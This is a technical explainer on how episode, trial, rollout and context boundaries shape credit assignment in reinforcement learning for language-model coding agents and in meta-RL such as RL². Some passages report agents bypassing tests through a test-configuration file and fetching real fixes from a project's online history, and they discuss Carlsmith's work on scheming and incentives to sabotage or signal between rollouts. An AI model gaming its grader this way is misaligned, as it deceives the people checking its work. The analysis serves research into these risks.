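# Episode and trial boundaries in reinforcement learning for language-model agents and in meta-reinforcement learning

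## Episodes, trials, rollouts and context windows

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use this method to train language models as agents, which work through a task by issuing many commands and reading what comes back. Meta-reinforcement learning, a branch of the field that predates such agents, trains a system on many related problems and lets it keep its memory over several attempts at each one, so that it becomes good at improving from one attempt to the next.

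Reinforcement learning for language-model agents and meta-reinforcement learning both divide behaviour into successive stretches and score each one. The position of the boundaries determines which consequences of an action can affect the program being trained. Authors use "episode" for quite different kinds of stretches, and they often assume that several distinct boundaries fall in the same place.

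### One task: a bug in a repository

To train a language model to repair software, a developer can use tasks that each consist of a past version of a repository (a project's folder of code), a written description of a bug, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 7,249 such tasks.

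The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the repository. In the otherwise similar setup of *What Broke & Why* (2026), the sandbox has no network connection, so the agent cannot fetch the answer from the internet. On each turn, the model generates a command, and the sandbox runs it and returns the output, which the model can see when it generates the next command. An attempt lasts dozens of turns, and the repair environments in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, allow up to 200. When the model issues the command "submit", the attempt ends and the trainer runs the tests. A repair that passes earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

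Everything the model generates and observes, from the bug description to that final number, the reward, is one rollout. The policy is the model with its current weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It assigns a probability to each possible next action based on what has happened so far. An episode is a run of interaction from a starting state to a terminal state. Here the submission is the terminal state, so the rollout contains one episode.

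### How a reward reaches an action

A reward arrives at a particular moment, but training has to adjust the actions that led up to it. The link between them is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, each one reduced by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a success 199 steps later adds about 0.14 to the return of the first action, and with γ at 1 it adds 1. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reports that practitioners in his field usually set γ to 1 because they aim to improve the output as a whole. In the repair task every reward before the last is zero, so with γ at 1 the first and last commands have the same return.

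Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that dominates the training of language models, use such a score to change the weights θ:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The right-hand factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the policy π more likely to take action a in situation s. Ψ measures how good the outcome was, and the update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The raw return could serve as Ψ, but it is a noisy measure, since an action that earns 1 is no better than the others if every action earns 1. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, and call the difference the advantage. The subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and removes much of the noise.

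Golubev and colleagues run ten rollouts on each bug and compare their rewards. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. If three rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65 (ignoring a penalty they add for very long rollouts). If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug in that round. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the command that located the faulty line gets the same credit as an unnecessary directory listing just before it. Golubev and colleagues therefore regard this kind of credit as noisy and inefficient.

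The update can ignore rewards from before an action, because they carry no information about that action. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of a public tutorial, states the principle this way: "Agents should really only reinforce actions on the basis of their consequences." The update then sums the rewards that follow the action, and this sum has to stop somewhere. In the chapter's sample code, it stops at a signal named "done". When the signal arrives, the code adds up the rewards, resets the environment and starts an empty list of rewards. The network has no memory, so there is nothing else to clear. The formulas don't require the end of an episode, the reset of the environment and the end of credit assignment to coincide, though a reader who learns from code like this could easily conclude that they are one event.

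### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in memory

The network in that code is unusual among current systems in having no memory at all. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a racing game to explain what memory adds. The tracks differ in how slippery they are, and the game does not reveal the slipperiness of a new track. General driving skill can sit in the weights, because it is the same everywhere. How far the car slid in the last bend is a fact about this track alone, and the weights do not change during a race. A recurrent network keeps such facts in its hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the latest observation. In RL², the best-known method of this kind, the step looks like this:

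$$\phi_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1})$$

The hidden state φ takes in the current state, the last action and the last reward. The weights θ stay fixed throughout.

There are therefore two learning processes. The outer loop is the training algorithm, which changes the weights slowly over very many tasks. The inner learner is the trained network's adaptation within a single task, which happens in its hidden state while its weights stay frozen. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe the inner learner as a learning algorithm produced by the outer loop rather than designed by a human.

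A language model's weights also stay fixed during a rollout. The only thing that changes on the model's side is the text in its context, which holds the bug description, the commands so far and their outputs. If the output of command 12 shows that the tests need a certain option, the model can use that fact in choosing command 13 because the output is in its context. Formally, a recurrent policy and a language model both choose actions as a function of fixed weights and a record of the past. Beck and colleagues remark that any policy that depends on its history could replace the recurrent network in RL². Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, where they class both adaptation in a hidden state and adaptation in a language model's context as "in-context".

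The parallel is imperfect because a hidden state compresses the past into a fixed size, whereas a context keeps the past word for word and grows until it is full. An RL² network also receives each reward as an input. The repair agent can run tests and read the results, but its reward comes only after it submits, so the reward never enters its context. An inner learner can hardly improve on an earlier attempt without some information about how that attempt went.

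### Four boundaries

The end of an episode is a terminal state: a submission, a lost game, the 200th turn. By itself it implies nothing about memory.

A trial is a series of episodes on one task during which the agent keeps its memory. It ends when the trainer clears the memory and moves on to another task. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes trials in which the end of an episode resets the state of the environment but not the task or the agent's memory. Beck and colleagues also call a trial a lifetime, and Hoppmann and Scholz call it a meta-episode. A whole trial can also be treated as one long episode of a larger problem in which the identity of the task is a hidden part of the state. Beck and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, which is one reason the word "episode" is ambiguous on its own.

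The context window is the limited amount of text that a language model can read when it produces its next token. Golubev and colleagues trained first with a window of about 65,000 tokens, then with one of about 131,000. Unlike a submission, the end of the window is unrelated to the state of the work and may come halfway through an edit. Some trainers discard the rollouts that run over. Golubev and colleagues advise caution because, in their setting, the agent in these rollouts was often stuck repeating itself. Discarding them removes examples that would have discouraged looping, so looping can become more common. Another option is compaction, in which a short summary replaces the nearly full context and the same rollout continues, so the episode extends past the end of the window.

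Resetting the environment means putting the outside world (files, running programs, a game board) back to a starting state. Some resets are more thorough than others. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for Amazon's coding agents in two weeks. When an agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes to the code, applies them in a separate grading sandbox, runs the tests there and releases both sandboxes. An earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the trainer now leaves such files out of the transfer. The service can also reuse a grading sandbox. The usual commands for restoring a repository do not restore the whole machine, so the service records a baseline of installed packages, home directories, running processes and other state, and restores it after each use. Anything outside the baseline could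 in principle pass from one grading to the next.

In the simplest agent training, the episode, trial, rollout and context window all share the same boundaries. These boundaries no longer coincide once a trainer keeps memory across attempts, compacts a context, or lets the model leave a file that a later rollout can open. Credit assignment need not stop at any of them.

### Two meanings of "episode"

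In his report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether training could produce models with goals that extend beyond the episode, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time that the designers have chosen to call an episode and at the end of which they give reward, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span of time within which an action's consequences can causally affect the training updates. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because updates respond only to effects that have already happened, and it may be far shorter.

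In his example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within a ten-minute window. If the updates depend only on what happens within ten minutes of an action, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long, and a model that ignores the eleventh minute loses no reward. But a model that aims to collect gold coins over all time might collect just as many within the window and receive the same reward. The concept therefore describes the direct pressure that training exerts, and experiments are needed to find out which goal a model ends up with. Likewise, in the repair task, a patch that passes today's tests but makes the code unmanageable next year earns a full reward.

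Carlsmith thinks that the two kinds of episode are often related, because designers tend to pick a unit that ends with a reward, after which the environment resets, and in which the model's actions have no obvious way of affecting later units. But the match needs to be checked. If a designer called the prediction of a single token an episode, for example, the two would differ, because ordinary training also rewards internal computation at one token that helps with later ones. Selection among models can also lengthen the span over which behavior is rewarded. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the developers keep whichever does best in the final game. This would favor any agent able to sacrifice earlier games for the last one, whatever the length of the episode in each agent's own training.

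Carlsmith acknowledges a borderline case for the definition. A supervisor might predict, minutes after an action, how many coins it will eventually bring in and reward the model accordingly, so the update would reflect a future that has not happened yet. Carlsmith excludes such cases by counting only effects that have already occurred, but grants that using such predictions is one way to train a model for long horizons with short episodes. At least one reader objected on the Alignment Forum that the concept is confused and that it makes some of Carlsmith's conclusions true by definition when they are at most likely. The objection matters less for comparing training setups, which only requires tracing which rewards enter the return of which actions in a given setup.

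### Four questions

Four questions do most of that tracing:

- What information passes from one stretch of behaviour to the next?
- Which later rewards does training credit to which earlier actions?
- What does the trainer reset or redraw between stretches?
- Across what span, therefore, does training reward the model for optimizing?

The gold coin example shows why the last answer depends on all the others. A model with two consecutive ten-minute windows can spend part of the first drawing a map of the field, which means collecting fewer coins then but may bring in more later. If the map survives, the field stays the same, and coins from the second window count towards the return of actions in the first, training reinforces drawing the map whenever the later gain exceeds the initial loss. If each window has its own return, the map is just as useful in the second window, but the actions that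 produced it are credited only with the lost coins, and an ordinary policy-gradient update makes them less likely. Some other algorithms can give a different result, as experiments with a prisoner's dilemma between successive episodes have shown. If the return is shared but the map is wiped, drawing it no longer affects the number of later coins, so those coins only add noise to its credit. Moving the coins to new random places between the windows has much the same effect, even if the model keeps its map.

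## RL²: memory kept across episodes of one task

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) presents a training method under which drawing a map of the gold-coin field would increase an agent's reward. Hoppmann and Scholz call the method the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners.

Duan and colleagues wanted agents to learn new tasks from less experience. They noted that the best Atari-playing systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, whereas the human player in one comparison had practised for two hours. They attributed the gap mostly to the prior knowledge that a person brings to a new game and an untrained network lacks. Instead of designing a faster learning algorithm by hand, they used the outer loop to produce one. The name RL² refers to one reinforcement learning process running inside another.

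### The procedure

One trial runs as follows.

1. The trainer draws a task from the training distribution, such as a maze with a particular layout and target position, and gives the network an empty hidden state.
2. The environment puts the agent in a start state, and the agent acts.
3. After each action the network receives four inputs: the new observation, the action it has just taken, the reward, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It updates its hidden state and chooses the next action.
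4. When an episode ends, the environment draws a fresh start state for the same task. The hidden state carries over.
5. After n episodes the trial is over. The trainer clears the hidden state and draws another task.

The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximize the expected discounted reward of the whole trial. For episodes of T steps, that is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

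where t counts steps from the start of the trial and does not return to zero when an episode ends. In the sample code from OpenAI's tutorial, the signal named "done" told the trainer to stop adding up rewards. In RL² the equivalent signal goes to the network, and the sum runs on past it. The network needs the flag because its memory continues while the world jumps back to the start. Without it, an agent that had just reached the target could mistake the jump for an effect of its last step.

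The rest of the outer loop is a standard policy-gradient algorithm with a second recurrent network as the baseline. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at the start of each episode, but these did no better.

Within a trial, the hidden state carries information from one episode to the next, and an action's return includes every later reward in the trial, discounted. A new episode changes only the agent's position in the environment, while a new trial changes the task and resets the hidden state. Rewards from the new trial don't count toward the returns of earlier actions, so an agent gains nothing by giving up reward in one trial to earn more in the next. The trial is therefore the incentivized episode in Carlsmith's terms, although Duan and colleagues use "episode" for the shorter unit.

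### A known arm and an unknown arm

A bandit problem is the simplest setting in which keeping memory across episodes matters. The agent faces several slot-machine arms, pulls one at each step and collects the payout. Nothing else in the environment changes. Duan and colleagues count each pull as an episode, so a trial of n episodes is n pulls on the same machines.

Suppose there are two arms. The first pays 0.6 on every pull, in every trial, and the agent has learned this in training. The second varies: in 40% of trials it pays 1 on every pull, and in the other 60% it pays nothing. For a single pull the known arm is better, since the unknown one pays 0.4 on average. But one pull of the unknown arm settles what it will pay for the rest of the trial. An agent that tries it first can stay with it if it pays and otherwise go back to the known arm, so each later pull earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6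 = 0.76 on average. Over n pulls it earns

$$0.4 + 0.76(n-1) = 0.76n - 0.36$$

against 0.6n for an agent that never tries. With two pulls, exploring loses (1.16 against 1.2). With three it wins (1.92 against 1.8), and with ten the margin is 7.24 to 6.

Whether training leads the agent to explore depends on the memory and on the return. The trainer can keep the memory between pulls or clear it, and can credit the first pull with the reward of the whole trial or only with its own. For three pulls without discounting, the first pull then has these expected returns, assuming that the agent makes the best use of whatever it remembers:

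| Memory between pulls | Reward credited to the first pull | Unknown arm first | Known arm first | Choice that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Whole trial | 1.92 | 1.80 | Unknown arm |
| Kept | That pull only | 0.40 | 0.60 | Known arm |
| Cleared | Whole trial | 1.60 | 1.80 | Known arm |
| Cleared | That pull only | 0.40 | 0.60 | Known arm |

Only the first arrangement, the one RL² uses, makes exploring worthwhile. If the memory is cleared and the return is summed, the agent pulls the known arm twice more whatever happened before, which adds the same 1.2 to the return for both choices.

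An agent that keeps its memory across episodes but is trained on a separate return for each one can still learn to use what it remembers. If it pulls the unknown arm by chance and finds that it gives a high reward, pulling it again earns 1 instead of 0.6, and the second pull's return reflects that. Training can also improve what the network stores, because the update for the second pull runs back through the hidden state to the computation that produced it. However, no return gives the first pull credit for the discovery, so training teaches the agent to use information it happens to have, but never to give up reward to get it. Better performance on a second attempt is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded the agent across attempts.

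A discount can undo the arrangement that works. If γ applies between pulls, exploring pays when

$$0.16\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) > 0.2$$

Exploration is worthwhile in a trial of three pulls only if γ is above about 0.72, and if γ is below 5/9, it is not worthwhile however long the trial is. Duan and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes exploration worthwhile in trials of three or more pulls.

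### Bandits, random tasks and mazes

In Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the trainer draws new probabilities for each trial. They compared the trained network with several hand-designed strategies, each tuned separately for each case. The strongest reference was the Gittins index, which gives each arm a score combining its record so far with the value of learning more about it. Always pulling the highest-scoring arm is optimal for an endless, discounted run of pulls, though in practice the scores must be approximated.

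With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 6.7 over 1,000 problems, compared with 6.7 for UCB1, 6.6 for the Gittins index, and 5.0 for random pulls. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² scored slightly higher than the Gittins index, 83.5 to 82.8. Such small advantages are plausible because most of the designed strategies are meant for very long runs, while the network was trained on the exact run length tested. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored clearly lower than the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7.

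In the second experiment, each task had 10 states, 5 actions, and random rewards and transitions between states, and each episode lasted 10 steps. In trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 and the best of the designed algorithms earned 150.2. In longer trials the order reversed, and with 100 episodes RL² earned 1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for the best designed algorithm. Duan and colleagues attribute RL²'s lead in short trials to the shortage of data. Ten episodes allow 100 steps, an average of two for each combination of state and action, which is far too few to learn the transitions. It is therefore sensible to settle early for a decent strategy. A network trained on trials of that length can learn to do so, whereas the designed algorithms keep exploring.

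In the third experiment, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw in the first person. It received 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step. A trial consisted of two episodes in the same maze with the target in the same place. On small mazes not seen in training, successful searches took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, a difference of about 0.5 in reward. On larger mazes, which were not used in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. When Duan and colleagues let the agent continue for five episodes, it did not speed up any further, and in some mazes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These numbers come from the best of several training runs, which differed greatly.

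The maze results show that the network carries useful information from one episode to the next. They are weaker evidence for the benefit of summing rewards across episodes, because searching for the target also earns the first episode's reward. An agent can therefore learn the target's location without giving up reward, and training with memory but a separate return for each episode might have produced much the same improvement.

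### Why the outer loop fell short

The 50-arm result could mean either that the network could not hold a good strategy for 500 pulls or that training failed to find one. To tell which, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning, which needs no reward, to train a network of the same design to reproduce the Gittins strategy's recorded choice at every step. On new problems this network did as well as the Gittins index, so the design was adequate and the problem was in the outer loop.

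Duan and colleagues do not say which part of the outer loop caused the shortfall, but two of its settings affect how much credit an action gets for later rewards. At a discount of 0.99, a reward 99 pulls later counts for 37% of its value, and one 499 pulls later for less than 1%. The parameter λ in their advantage estimate sets how much of an action's credit comes from the rewards that followed and how much from the baseline network's forecast of them. For the bandits λ was 0.3, so almost all credit for rewards beyond the next few pulls came from the forecast. In the two-arm example, the forecast for the last two pulls should rise to 2 when the unknown arm gives a reward and be 1.2 when it does not. Until the baseline network has learned this difference, the exploring pull gets too little credit. These settings cannot be the whole explanation, because with only 5 arms the shortfall at 500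 pulls was about 1%.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) identifies a different failure, which occurs even in simple bandits. Exploring helps only if the agent then acts reliably on what it found, and a network at the start of training does not. Suppose the agent in the two-arm example acts on the result of its first pull a fraction q of the time (staying with an arm that gave a reward, leaving one that did not) and does the opposite otherwise. Each later pull then earns 0.24 + 0.52q on average. Trying the unknown arm beats always pulling the known one only if q is above about 0.88 in a trial of three pulls, or about 0.74 in a trial of ten. An untrained network's q is close to 0.5, so the early updates discourage exploring, and once the agent has stopped exploring it has no discoveries to practise acting on.

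Norman and Clune tested this with bandits in which one arm always gives an above-average reward that is not the highest available. RL² settled on the safe arm and earned 56.1. Thompson sampling, a hand-designed strategy that picks arms according to how likely they are to be the best, earned 123.3. Norman and Clune report that longer training did not help. In two of their three test domains, they also built versions in which exploring does not lower reward at first, and the older methods did significantly better in these. Their remedy trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy gets credit only for how well the exploiting policy does afterwards, and this method earned 127.7.

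This doesn't contradict the good bandit results of 2016. At the start of one of those trials every arm is equally unknown, so the first pull gives up no expected reward, and exploring further gives up some reward only later, often a small amount. But it does qualify the two-arm calculation, which establishes what behavior the objective rewards, because a training run may still produce different behavior.

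### What the hidden state holds

The agent has to infer which task it is in, so a good agent tracks the probability of each possible task given everything so far. These probabilities are its belief. *RL³* (2023), which extends the method, notes that an agent needs only its belief and the current state to act optimally. In the two-arm example, the belief is a single number, the probability that the unknown arm pays. It starts at 0.4 and moves to 1 or 0 after one pull of that arm. The agent also needs to know how many pulls remain, because exploring with two left is a mistake.

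Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, asked whether a trained RL² network carries a belief of this kind from one episode to the next. They built a second agent, RL¹, and cleared its internal state at the end of every episode. From the second episode on, its observations included the task's identity. RL¹ cannot learn from its experience across episodes, so if it performs like RL², knowing the task's identity is enough to explain what RL² gains from its memory.

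The comparison used two small environments. In the first, one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and a trial has 10 pulls. Both agents picked an arm at random, then chose the rewarding arm nine times, for an average reward of 9.5 per trial. The second environment is a corridor with the goal at either the left or the right end, and a trial has two episodes. Both agents searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, and both averaged 15.5 steps to the goal.

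Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief about the current task. The results fit this conclusion, but both environments have only two tasks, and the only thing an agent could usefully remember in either is a single yes-or-no fact. Equal scores show that this fact is sufficient, but not what else the hidden state contains or what it would contain with thousands of possible tasks. Alver and Precup deliberately chose simple environments to keep the comparison readable.

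The experiment also doesn't test the incentive to explore. RL¹ learns the identity of the task after the first episode, whatever it does in that episode. In these environments an agent gives up no reward to get this information, because either arm reveals the answer and the search for the goal is necessary anyway. In the example with the known and the unknown arm, RL¹ would take the safe 0.6 first, learn the task afterward, and earn 2.12 over three pulls. RL² would have to try the unknown arm first to get the same information, and would earn 1.92.

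If the memory does hold a belief about which training task the agent is in, that would explain some reported failures. Other researchers had found that an RL² agent trained to make a simulated ant-like robot walk forwards could not make it walk backwards. Alver and Precup say this is to be expected, because walking backwards was not one of the tasks the network had learned to form beliefs about. They explain poor performance with rare rewards in a similar way, since an agent that receives no reward has little to update its belief with. Both explanations came after the fact, but they point to a limit on "learning to learn" here, because the inner learner is fast as a result of choosing among possibilities that the outer loop has already covered.

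### Trials in later systems

Later work kept the trial and mostly changed the memory and the scale. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a neighbouring field, still describes the method as Duan and colleagues did. The memory can now be the context of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Some trainers leave the reward of the first few episodes out of the objective, and others have applied the trial to language models.

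The largest test came from DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, which trained an agent called AdA and presented it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The paper uses "trial" for a single attempt and "episode" for the series of attempts, the reverse of the usual terms. In the usual terms, AdA has one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each, in a simulated three-dimensional world whose rules may be hidden from it. In one task the agent must hold a black cube, which it has to create by bringing the right two objects together. Bringing the wrong pair together destroys the objects it needs. After each episode the environment returns to its initial state, but the agent keeps its memory, and discounting continues at the same rate across the boundary. AdA also receives the number of episodes remaining, which the two-arm agent would need too.

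With more episodes, AdA did better in its last one on over 80% of the held-out tasks. The team tested it with up to 13 episodes, more than twice the training maximum. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as steeply as human players. Of the kinds of memory tested, a transformer with an effective memory of 1,800 steps, enough for six episodes of the maximum length, did best. A plain recurrent network of the type used in 2016 failed to adapt in this world.

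AdA's success does not clearly show that the agent sacrifices early reward for later reward, even though its objective would reward doing so. Norman and Clune cite the DeepMind team's remark that the agent always maximized the return of the current attempt, and they suspect that AdA's tasks seldom required a sacrifice. The black cube is consistent with this, since the agent can score only by trying out pairs of objects, which is also how it learns the rule.

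*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the multi-episode trial but splits the memory in two. A detailed memory records every step and is cleared at the start of each episode. When an episode ends, the system stores a compact summary of it. In later episodes the policy uses these summaries together with the detailed memory, but it can no longer access the individual steps of earlier episodes. The outer loop still trains over full trials, and the policy receives the same four inputs at each step as in the 2016 work. The split mainly saves computation, because the computation a transformer needs to look back over its full history grows with the square of the history's length. In mazes that give a reward only at the goal, with up to ten episodes in the same maze, Najar and colleagues found that the system moved on to new regions and repeated fewer of its earlier paths.

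## Standard agent training: one rollout, then a reset

Most trainers of language-model agents give the model one attempt at a task and one reward, then clear its context and delete its sandbox. An RL² agent, by contrast, starts its second episode with whatever its memory kept from the first.

### From a bug report to a reward

Two technical reports document this arrangement. *GLM-5* (2026) covers a large general model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) covers a smaller model for coding agents. The GLM-5 team turned issues and fixes from thousands of repositories into more than 10,000 environments. Each environment has tests that should start passing once the bug is fixed, and tests that already pass and must keep passing. The Qwen team also planted bugs in working code. It kept a bug only if existing tests failed with the bug in place and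 passed again once it was removed, which produced about 800,000 tasks.

For each rollout, the trainer starts a sandbox from a stored image of the task's environment and puts the bug description into a context that holds little else. The sandbox keeps its state between the model's turns. In the Amazon service that Yan and colleagues describe, one shell process stays open between commands, so the working directory, edited files and background programs all persist. In their sampled traces, the sandbox spent 74 to 91% of its time waiting for the model to generate its next action.

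When the model stops, the Qwen team's system runs the tests in a separate container and bases the reward on the results. The verdict can depend on the grading conditions as well as the patch. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of 500 reference patches received different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

The trainer then updates the weights. GLM-5's update uses only the tokens the model generated and ignores the tool outputs, because the model did not choose them. The sandbox is deleted. *KLong* (2026), which covers agents for very long tasks, calls this practice "use-and-destroy". The next rollout on the same bug starts with the original files and a context that contains nothing from the last attempt.

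### Parallel rollouts

Trainers usually run several rollouts of each task and compare their rewards. The standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and the group of rollouts can be large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists 8 rollouts per prompt for instruction following, 32 for search and 128 for tool use.

The rollouts in a group have no access to one another, so if one discovers at its tenth command that the tests need a special option, the others have to discover it for themselves. Yan and colleagues' training runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes and used between 24 and 88 task images each, so an image typically served several hundred sandboxes. Each time, the model began without any record of its earlier attempts.

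Developers have to enforce this isolation. In a check of an earlier version of the Amazon service, an unrelated program on the same cluster ran commands inside the sandboxes. With such access to a grading sandbox, it could have changed the reward. The service now requires a separate access token for each sandbox. The Qwen team left the network open because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. During training, agents began using it to fetch the real fix from the project's online history. The team then blocked any command that combines a repository link with a network tool. An open network could, in principle, also carry messages between rollouts.

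The rollouts in a group still share a weight update and a mean reward, which GLM-5's objective subtracts from each rollout's reward. If three of ten rollouts pass, each of the three has an advantage of 0.7. If one of them could leave a hint that let five more pass, the mean would rise to 0.8 and that rollout's advantage would fall to 0.2. A group baseline would thus discourage helping other rollouts and favour sabotaging them if rollouts could affect one another. Isolation prevents both, and it justifies the usual claim that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged.

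The weight update can even reach a rollout that is still running. Coding rollouts vary greatly in length, so many trainers update the model as results come in. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up that pauses an unfinished rollout, loads the new weights and resumes from the same text. One rollout may therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model. The GLM-5 team discards a rollout if the oldest of these versions lags too far behind the current one.

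### One rollout and a critic

When rollouts are trained in groups, the trainer has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by running one rollout per prompt and replacing the group mean with a critic, a baseline network like the one in RL², which predicts the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that point. The prediction changes during the rollout, so different commands can receive different credit, whereas a group mean gives them all the same credit.

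Hou and colleagues adapt the advantage calculation to agents by skipping tool outputs, so that the last token of one command connects directly to the first token of the next. They also set the parameter λ to 1 − 1/(1.5 l) for a rollout of l tokens. Without discounting, what happens at the end of the rollout then still enters the first token's advantage at about half weight. With the λ of 0.3 from the RL² bandit experiments, it would have almost no weight.

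They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks, with limits of 300 turns and 128,000 tokens. The untrained model solved 23.0% of the tasks. Training with groups raised this to 27.0%, and training with the critic raised it to 29.8%, 14 more tasks than with groups. They report that the developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used the method in its agent training.

The method depends on a good critic. Hou and colleagues train theirs on a large amount of data beforehand, while Bai and colleagues tried skipping this step. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics with a Python tool. The critic version was 6.0 points behind the group version after 100 steps and 1.4 points ahead after 500. When the model answered in a single response without tools, the critic version was still 1.7 points behind at the end. Bai and colleagues attribute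 the slow start to the critic, whose early forecasts were worse than always guessing the average. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) presents a method with neither a group nor a critic.

A critic changes how a trainer distributes credit within a rollout and removes the dependence on other rollouts' rewards. The calculation still ends at the rollout's last token, so later events don't affect the credit.

### Three test runs in one rollout

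Within those limits, an agent can learn a good deal during a rollout. Suppose a shop's software prints wrong due dates on some invoices. From the code, the agent identifies six equally likely causes, each with its own fix, and it has time for three test runs before it must submit.

One strategy is to guess a fix, run the tests and try another fix if they fail. After three failures, the agent submits a fourth fix without testing it. This strategy succeeds in four cases out of six.

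The other strategy always succeeds, but it uses the first test run only to gather information. The agent adds statements that print intermediate values and changes nothing else, so this run is certain to fail. The output rules out four of the six causes. In the second run the agent tries a fix for one of the remaining two, and the tests fail again. In the third it tries the other fix, the tests pass, and it submits.

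A rollout has a single final reward, which is 1 for printing and 2/3 on average for guessing. If half the rollouts in a large group print and half guess, the mean reward is about 5/6, and under GLM-5's objective the printing rollouts have an advantage of about +1/6 and the guessing rollouts −1/6 on average. With a group mean, this credit goes to every token in the rollout, including those of the wrong fix in the second run. A well-trained critic would forecast 5/6 at the start and 1 once the agent had chosen to print, so the credit would go mostly to that choice. If each test run were instead an episode with its own return, the printing run would earn 0 and a first guess would earn 1/6 on average, so training would discourage printing.

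The two-arm bandit creates the same incentive. In terms of incentives, the rollout corresponds to a whole trial in RL², and each test run corresponds to an episode. The model can explore and then exploit within a single rollout.

Also, unlike the exploring pull in the bandit, a failed test run does not lower the total reward unless the trainer penalizes the turns or tokens it uses. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with every step beyond a threshold, and K2-Horizon's trainers penalize tool calls. In the invoice example, both strategies take 2.5 test runs on average, so a penalty per run would not change which is better. If that penalty were more than one third of the reward, it would be better to submit the first guess without testing.

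The Qwen team observed that the average rollout grew from 50 to 130 turns during training. This is consistent with the model learning to keep trying, though the turn count doesn't show how many turns were retries. Persistence can also be wasteful. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its model often checks its own work redundantly, which pushes it past its 128,000-token limit on some tool-use benchmarks.

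### What a retry lacks

The analogy between a rollout and a trial is weakest between tries. RL² resets the environment between episodes, but within a rollout the files stay as the agent left them. When the agent in the invoice example applies the correct fix, the wrong one is still in the code unless the agent has removed it. If the leftover edit breaks a test that used to pass, the reward is 0 even though the due dates are now right. The agent therefore has to learn to undo its failed changes. Some damage, such as deleting a file that the agent cannot recreate, may be impossible to repair within the rollout.

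Persistence also has the advantage that finished work carries over along with knowledge. An agent that has corrected three of four faulty files needs to correct only the fourth, whereas an RL² agent that has found the target in a maze must walk there again in the next episode. This also makes success on a third try weaker evidence of learning than success in a third episode, since the agent may have needed only one more edit.

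The feedback also differs. A coding agent sees the output of its own test runs instead of its reward, and those tests may differ from the ones that decide the reward. For its planted bugs, the Qwen team withholds the test files that would expose the bug, so the agent has to write its own test, which can pass while the withheld tests fail. The agent also decides when each try ends and how many to make.

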